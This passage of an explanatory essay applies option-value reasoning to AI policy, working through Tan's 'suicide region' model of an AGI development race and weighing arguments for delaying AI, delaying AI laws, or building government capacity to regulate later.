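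Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite nuclear power as a warning about excessive regulation. They say that rules that made nuclear power so expensive have probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. They give no calculation to support this, but such deaths would be as irreversible as any harm a new technology might cause.

An analyst has to avoid counting such losses twice. The model already includes what the planner gives up during the wait, which is the 5 that conversion would have brought in the first period. If AI could save lives this year, the lives lost by waiting belong in that number. Delay has a further cost only if it also makes later adoption less valuable, for instance because researchers leave the field. In the land example, suppose that waiting reduces the later benefit of conversion from 50 to B. Waiting for news is then worth

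0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × B

This is more than 55 as long as B is above 25. Waiting is still better unless the delay permanently destroys at least half of the later benefit.

### Races that remove the gain from waiting

A developer may also gain nothing by waiting if a rival will go ahead anyway. Two companies that race to build data centers risk mainly their own money, but a dangerous AI system could harm both developers, whichever one deployed it. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) applies option theory to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental task a person can.

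Let V be the value of safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the loss to each developer from a catastrophe. If the second developer gets a share S of the gains, the payoffs are

First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether the developer deploys first or lets its rival deploy, so it cancels out. Suppose V is 100, π is 80%, I is 10, D is 500 and the winner takes everything. Deploying first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, while letting the rival deploy is worth −100. A developer that is sure its rival will deploy does better by going first, even though its expected payoff is negative. Tan calls the range of such cases the suicide region.

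Tan predicts that a smaller disaster would not stop the race by itself. It might convince everyone that D is larger, but D cancels out. The disaster could even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If a developer puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%, raising D from 500 to 1,000 raises the advantage of going first from 120 to 170.

But the race is avoidable under these payoffs. If neither developer deploys, each gets zero, which is better than −30. So a developer that could rely on its rival to hold back would do the same, unlike the companies in the data-center example. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, but agrees that a developer could safely wait if it could verify that its rival was far from being able to deploy. The danger would return as the rival got closer.

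Changing the payoffs could also stop the race. In the example, deploying first would no longer be attractive if the developer had to pay an extra penalty of more than 350 after a catastrophe. Because it might be impossible to collect the penalty at that point, Tan suggests taking a deposit in advance. An agreement that gave the second developer at least 44% of the gains would also make deploying first unattractive.

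The result also depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. Tewari cites the 2026 AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, as evidence that the leading model providers are converging. The assumption therefore describes the market poorly so far, though AGI might change that.

### Three policies from one argument

People have used the value of keeping options open to argue for adopting AI more slowly, for regulating it more slowly, and for rapidly increasing governments' ability to regulate it.

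| Policy | What its supporters consider hard to undo | What they hope to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delay AI | The spread of the technology | Whether it is harmful |
| Delay AI laws | The laws | Which problems actually arise |
| Prepare governments to act later | Premature rules, and years lost before agencies are ready | What advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is |

The AEI article on AI bills points out that regulators can already use consumer protection law, product recalls and discrimination cases against harmful uses of AI. The option to wait is worth more if those powers can contain harm in the meantime. The article also says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But detection helps only if someone can still act on what is found.

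Winter and Bullock agree that early rules can be a mistake and are often hard to change. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made almost obsolete. But they argue that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so those that wait until the danger is obvious will be too late. They therefore want governments to prepare now while avoiding heavy regulation. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) lists reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and better hiring among the first steps.

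This preparation could help whether a country adopts AI slowly or quickly. News has no value to a government that cannot understand or act on it. In the land example, if the planner can act on the news only with probability a, waiting is worth 50 + 20a, so waiting is better than converting at once only if a is above 0.25. A country that adopts AI quickly in order to learn also needs officials who can spot the harm and order a withdrawal.

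Winter and Bullock go further, arguing that governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on keeping options open, since even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. The model implies a limit on that spending. In the land example, the ability to act on news raises the planner's expected result from 55 to 70, so it is worth at most 15. The equivalent figure for AI could be enormous, but each measure still has to improve some later decision by more than it costs. Bullock acknowledges that governments could also misuse the powers or apply them too early.
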